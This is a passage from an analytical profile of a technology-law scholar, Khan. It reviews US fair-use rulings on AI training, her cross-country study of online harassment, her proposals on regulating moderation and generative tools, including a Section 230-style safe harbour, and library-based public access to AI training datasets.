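In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas became the first US judge to decide whether copying works to train AI was fair use, according to Englund and Marino's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (2025). He ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a search engine on material from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw.

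That May, the Copyright Office reported that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Its view was closer to Hart's position at the listening session than to Damle's.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for developers on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge considered the training of models on books separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library, and held that the training was fair use but the storage was not. This is the closest a court has come to the stage-by-stage examination Khan asked for in her 2023 draft. However, Khan wanted development decisions to inform the fair use analysis of a generative tool, and the judge did not let the piracy count against the training.

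Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Mills calls this a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material, but the judge had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the sum is better evidence of what piracy can cost. The distinction between training and piracy does little to help the artists in the 2023 paper, because developers can often copy their pictures from public web pages instead of pirate sites.

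The judge in the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, separated the stages less sharply. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, and he assessed the downloading in light of the training it served. He gave more weight to the danger that AI-generated books might flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones without copying any of them. Sag notes that the court adopted his term "indirect substitution" for this harm but disagreed with his conclusion about the fourth factor. Meta still won, largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of such harm. The theory turns the AI art paper's complaint about unfair competition into a legal argument, but artists would have to show lost sales, which the paper's abstract does not do.

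The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling against ROSS on 29 September 2026. It was the first US appellate decision on AI training and fair use, and it did not involve generative AI. ROSS's search engine answered legal questions with passages from existing court opinions, which anyone may copy freely. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with relevant and irrelevant passages. LegalEase and a subcontractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write. The case concerned 2,243 of these headnotes. Khan's advice to look beyond generative tools was sound, since this case is one of the most important precedents on AI training.

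ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the court focused on the purpose of the finished product rather than this intermediate step. Both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best". Damle had urged the Copyright Office to judge intermediate copies by their ultimate purpose, expecting this to protect developers, but in this case it helped defeat ROSS.

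ROSS's decision to base its training questions on the headnotes was especially damaging. It could have used about ten million uncopyrighted opinions, but the headnotes were quicker to use. The court held that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying, and found that ROSS had taken more than it needed. The second factor slightly favoured ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual, but the fourth went against it because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. The court examined the kind of development decision Khan wanted courts to consider, and did so under the existing test, which suggests that part of her proposal may be unnecessary.

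The way ROSS obtained the material played only a small part in the Third Circuit's decision. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* describes Thomson Reuters' argument that ROSS acted in bad faith by going through LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. According to Brinsa, the court dealt with good faith in a footnote. ROSS had tried to enter Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that this broke the terms of service, and one employee had posed as a solo practitioner. The court said this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters. Courts have therefore not agreed on how to treat the way developers get their data. *Bartz* made it a separate issue, *Kadrey* judged it largely by the purpose of the training, and the Third Circuit gave it little weight. Canadian news publishers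 who sued Anthropic in October 2026 are taking another approach and, Mills reports, have brought claims under the DMCA for circumventing technological protections.

The reach of the ROSS ruling is in dispute. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads it in rightsholders' favour. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her holding rests on a company having copied a competitor's material for a highly similar purpose, which makes it narrower than the rule in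 Mills's headline, that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect parties to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, says the wider question of training on copyrighted work was still unsettled on 5 November 2026.

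The Third Circuit also did not need to decide whom a copyright holder should pursue when one company prepares training data and another uses it. LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied the headnotes, but ROSS did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what they did.

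## From Harvard to Cleveland State: platforms and public access to datasets, 2023 to 2026

After Yale, Khan spent September 2023 to August 2024 as a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where she studied how to govern the development and deployment of AI. She was also a visiting policy fellow at the AI Now Institute. Her undated profile there lists her subjects as the role of courts in shaping AI governance proposals and the regulation of open AI models. It also describes her as then at Harvard, so the two fellowships probably overlapped.

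Khan joined Cleveland State University College of Law in August 2024. The college said she was the first Pakistani woman hired as a tenure-track technology law professor in the United States, and that she would remain a faculty affiliate of the Yale and Harvard centres. She teaches intellectual property, AI law, and law and technology. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she also works with lawyers and civil society groups on AI regulation in the global south, including children's privacy.

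### Online harassment in 14 countries

While at Yale, Khan had joined a study of how people in different countries view online abuse and what they want done about it. For the 2023 paper, *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues surveyed 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean states, which they count as the fourteenth country. Participants imagined four experiences: someone spreading malicious rumours about them on social media, sharing sexual photographs taken without their permission, insulting them, or sending them malicious messages from fake accounts. For each, they rated on a five-point scale how concerned they would be for their psychological wellbeing, safety and family's reputation, and how far they would consider it sexual harassment. They then rated seven remedies.

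Participants considered the photographs the most harmful, with an average of 4.20, followed by rumours (3.42), malicious messages (3.20) and insults (2.93). Women gave higher ratings than men, but country predicted the answers better than gender did. National averages ranged from 3.98 in Colombia to 2.79 in the United States. According to the abstract, participants everywhere else perceived more harm than Americans, though Russia's average, 2.80, was practically the same as the American one.

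Across the whole sample, participants rated removing the content highest (4.18), followed by banning the offender (4.07), and rated payment lowest (3.16). Participants in most countries were keener than Americans on payment, public apologies and naming the offender, though these were not their favourite remedies. Most people wanted what platforms already do, and the other remedies would add to that.

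Schoenebeck and colleagues recommend that platforms adapt their rules to each country, with local community leaders guiding the discussion. Their evidence for differences between countries is only suggestive. They recruited participants through commercial survey panels in most places but by word of mouth in Mongolia and the Caribbean, and they warn against comparing particular pairs of countries. Country explained at most 18% of the variation in any harm rating, so people within each country disagreed widely. Local rules can also help governments censor speech. The paper mentions Malaysia asking Facebook and YouTube to remove a blogger's posts that insulted Muslims, and India punishing users who criticised its prime minister. A platform that followed the recommendation would need a way to distinguish a community's wishes from its government's.

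### Regulating how speech tools are built

Platforms rely heavily on software to enforce their rules, and the software works much worse in languages other than English. Schoenebeck and colleagues also recall that Facebook once removed a photograph of two men kissing after flagging it as "graphic sexual content". An appeal could restore that photograph, but the software might still flag similar ones.

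*Framing Online Speech Governance as an Algorithmic Accountability Issue* (Khan, 2024) addresses this problem. According to the abstract, law and policy have mostly dealt with moderation errors case by case and have neglected how companies develop the tools. Language models such as ChatGPT complicate matters because they produce speech as well as filter it. Khan proposes regulating moderation and generation tools together, through algorithmic accountability, and points to features they share. One such feature, clear from her earlier work, is that both learn from material that people selected and often labelled. In the Facebook case, a regulator following her approach might ask who labelled the training pictures, whether the company had tested the software on pictures of same-sex couples, and what it changed after discovering the mistake.

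The volume of posts supports her. X and Snapchat each moderate hundreds of millions of posts a year, according to the R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, and no appeals process could review them all. But R Street, a free-market think tank, notes that automated tools keep people from seeing disturbing material. If new rules made companies slower to update those tools, more abuse could stay online.

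In the US the main obstacle is the First Amendment. A platform can argue that choosing which posts to carry is its own speech, and that a law about how it trains its moderation software interferes with that speech. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justices Barrett and Alito took different views of whether the Constitution protects moderation by algorithm. Balkin (2023), a constitutional scholar at Yale, expected people who want to impose public duties on digital companies to recast disputes about speech as technical, statutory and administrative questions. Khan's proposal does this, but it only partly avoids the First Amendment problem. A duty to publish error rates for each language would be fairly easy to defend, but a duty to reduce errors in moderating political posts would be much harder because the government would have to define an error.

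### A safe harbour for generative AI

Moderation and generation also differ in who can be sued. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over material that other people provide, so someone defamed in a post can usually sue its author but not the website. Cistulli (2025) explains in *Generative AI and Section 230* that a service loses this protection if it significantly helps create the harmful content.

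Commentators disagree about whether a chatbot's answer comes from "other people". Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when AI only extracts quotes or snippets, but that a chatbot's new text looks more like "authored speech". Louis Shaheen, in an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026), argues that the statute does protect chatbots, because their outputs stem from users' prompts, but considers that result harmful.

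Recent cases have gone against the companies. In March 2026, a federal court in California decided *Bouck v. Meta*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter write that if other courts follow it, platforms may lose Section 230 protection for advertising that their own AI tools produce. In July, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a claim that Google's Bard chatbot had defamed him, Claims Journal (2026) reported. By contrast, Crowell & Moring advises in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that platforms may still have protection when they use generative AI to moderate. This difference does not defeat Khan's case for regulating the two kinds of tool together, since the law could require a company to test both even if people could sue it over only one.

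Khan's CV lists a planned article, "Platform Safe Harbor for Generative AI", which proposes a new protection for platforms that host AI output or let users create it. Platforms would have to respond to problems at two stages, the user's prompt and the AI's output. Khan gave a talk called "Prompt Moderation" at Harvard Law School in May 2024.

If someone asks a chatbot to write a convincing rumour that a neighbour is a thief, the user has supplied the lie, and the platform is in much the same position as a website hosting a malicious post. It could refuse the prompt or act against the user. But if another user asks who the neighbour is and the chatbot invents a criminal conviction, checking prompts would not prevent the harm, because nothing is wrong with the prompt.

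A safe harbour is hard to justify in the second case. Section 230 still lets the victim of a defamatory post sue the person who wrote it, but no human wrote the invented conviction, so protecting the company could leave the neighbour with nobody to sue. It would also free the company from liability even though it is best able to prevent such errors. Khan has argued elsewhere that developers should not be able to pass on responsibility.

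The law could answer much of this objection by protecting only companies that, for example, test their models and correct reported errors, but the abstract sets no conditions. The DMCA's approach of removing an item after a complaint would not be enough, because a chatbot can repeat a false claim in new words. The company would have to filter the answers or change the model.

Khan's proposal makes more sense for a small website that offers another company's chatbot and cannot retrain it. Such sites also have reason to want clear rules. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (August 2026), Cope criticised a federal appeals court's decision that platforms cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies them Section 230 immunity. A site with a good defence may now have to pay for a long case before an appeals court considers that defence.

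### Access to datasets as a public good

On 16 January 2026, Khan presented "Access to Datasets" at the Law & Technology Workshop, an online seminar. She also took the paper to the Association of American Law Schools' annual meeting in New Orleans that month. In her earlier essay "Open", she had warned that open data can leave people without recourse. The new paper addresses the opposite danger, that useful data will become available only to a few companies.

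The abstract describes how companies send automated crawlers to copy websites, which bear the cost of answering them. Wikipedia has faced growing demand from crawlers, while Reddit and various digital archives have limited scraping. Amanda Watson of the Harvard Law School Library told Harvard Law Today that companies were also scraping library websites and "often overwhelming our systems". When a site blocks crawlers, it may also shut out a student collecting data for a thesis, while a company that copied the site earlier keeps its copy. Khan sees these measures as part of a wider retreat from open access. Reddit is a weaker example than Wikipedia, however, because it sells access to its data and has a commercial reason to stop free copying.

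Khan wants the law to recognise access to AI datasets as a "core public good", comparable to open libraries and an open internet, because AI will shape how society produces knowledge. Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A dataset meets only the first condition, since its owner can restrict access to it. But that condition supports her practical case, because any number of researchers can use one well-made dataset, while every new crawl burdens the website again.

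She thinks libraries could supply such datasets. They hold varied, well-catalogued collections. By contrast, she describes some of today's open datasets as poor in quality, untraceable and culturally narrow. Her example is Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, which she says released "over a million books in more than 250 languages" in summer 2025.

The initiative's own report, *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), gives a slightly smaller number. The team analysed 1,075,899 volumes but released only the 983,004 they had identified as public domain. The figure of more than 250 languages also describes the full collection, which does less to counter cultural narrowness than that number suggests. English accounts for about 47% of the volumes, and English, German and French together make up three-quarters of the text. Some smaller languages still benefit,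 since 230 languages have more than a million tokens (words or parts of words) each, and the report notes that even a few million can matter for a language with little other training data.

Copyright is the main reason for the collection's limits, because a library needs permission or a fair use defence to offer newer works. About 60% of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920, so a model trained only on them would have little information about modern medicine or law. According to the report, the books also contain racism and colonial attitudes.

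### The Public Interest Corpus

Khan helped advise the Public Interest Corpus, a project to work out how libraries could do this. Authors Alliance and Northeastern University launched it in December 2024, and Cleveland State University lists her on the project's advisory board from 2024 to 2025. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* lists 13 advisers, mostly librarians and academics, so the project's conclusions are not necessarily hers.

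Authors Alliance's final report, released in April 2026, recommends a service for academic and non-profit researchers. It suggests working with an existing organisation such as HathiTrust, a non-profit that stores books digitised by research libraries, rather than building a service from scratch. On copyright, Authors Alliance relies on decisions that allowed computers to search and analyse books, and on the 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta. It treats the ruling against ROSS, which an appeals court has since upheld, as a case about directly competing commercial products. That gives a non-commercial library service a reasonable defence, but the line between non-commercial and commercial use could be hard to police. A researcher might train a model at a university and later sell it, so the report advises extra care with downstream commercial uses.

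The costs look manageable as long as the work uses books that others have already scanned. The Mellon Foundation gave $350,000 for the planning stage, Cohen reports. It has since awarded $5 million over five years for a successor, Transparent Books, according to Northeastern University Library's *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books*. HathiTrust will run the project with the same two partners. It has 19 million digitised volumes, so the grant comes to about 26 cents a volume. The money will pay for better catalogue information, interactive search and verified text for research, including for training specialised language models. The partners still have to find a way to sustain the service after the grant ends.

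Scanning the books was a much larger job, and Harvard's million volumes came from its work with Google. A student report from the Information Law and Policy Lab examined the legal status of Google's scans from European libraries, amid concern that exclusive access to so much public domain material would give Google a significant advantage in AI.

That history bears on whether large companies would gain most from public datasets, the most awkward question for Khan's proposal. They have the computing power to train on whatever a library releases, while a small university may be able to do little with 242 billion tokens, and public datasets would not change that. Microsoft and OpenAI have also both funded the Harvard initiative. But public datasets would still narrow the gap in data, because the largest companies already have huge collections and another million old books may matter less to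 them than to a researcher who has none.

Harvard initially released its text under a non-commercial licence, and Transparent Books is also limited to non-commercial use. Such terms may restrain large companies, but they also exclude start-ups that cannot afford to license books elsewhere. They are more restrictive than the open library in Khan's comparison, where readers can use what they learn to start a business.

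Librarians and their allies also disagree about how much control to keep. Watson wanted libraries to agree on joint terms for dealing with AI companies, so that none had to negotiate alone. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) objects to a proposed protocol for special collections that would require institutional control, attribution and compensation. It argues that libraries exist to preserve and look after material, not to control its use, and that these demands resemble those of the publishing and music industries.

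Khan's work on traditional knowledge gives a reason for controlling data that is unrelated to protecting an industry. In another unfinished article listed on her CV, she examines how indigenous and other marginalised communities lose control of their data, and its meaning, once it becomes openly available, and what the institutions hosting it owe them. The Berkman Klein Center also lists articles on AI and access to knowledge and on the governance of cultural property among her recent work, without giving titles or dates.
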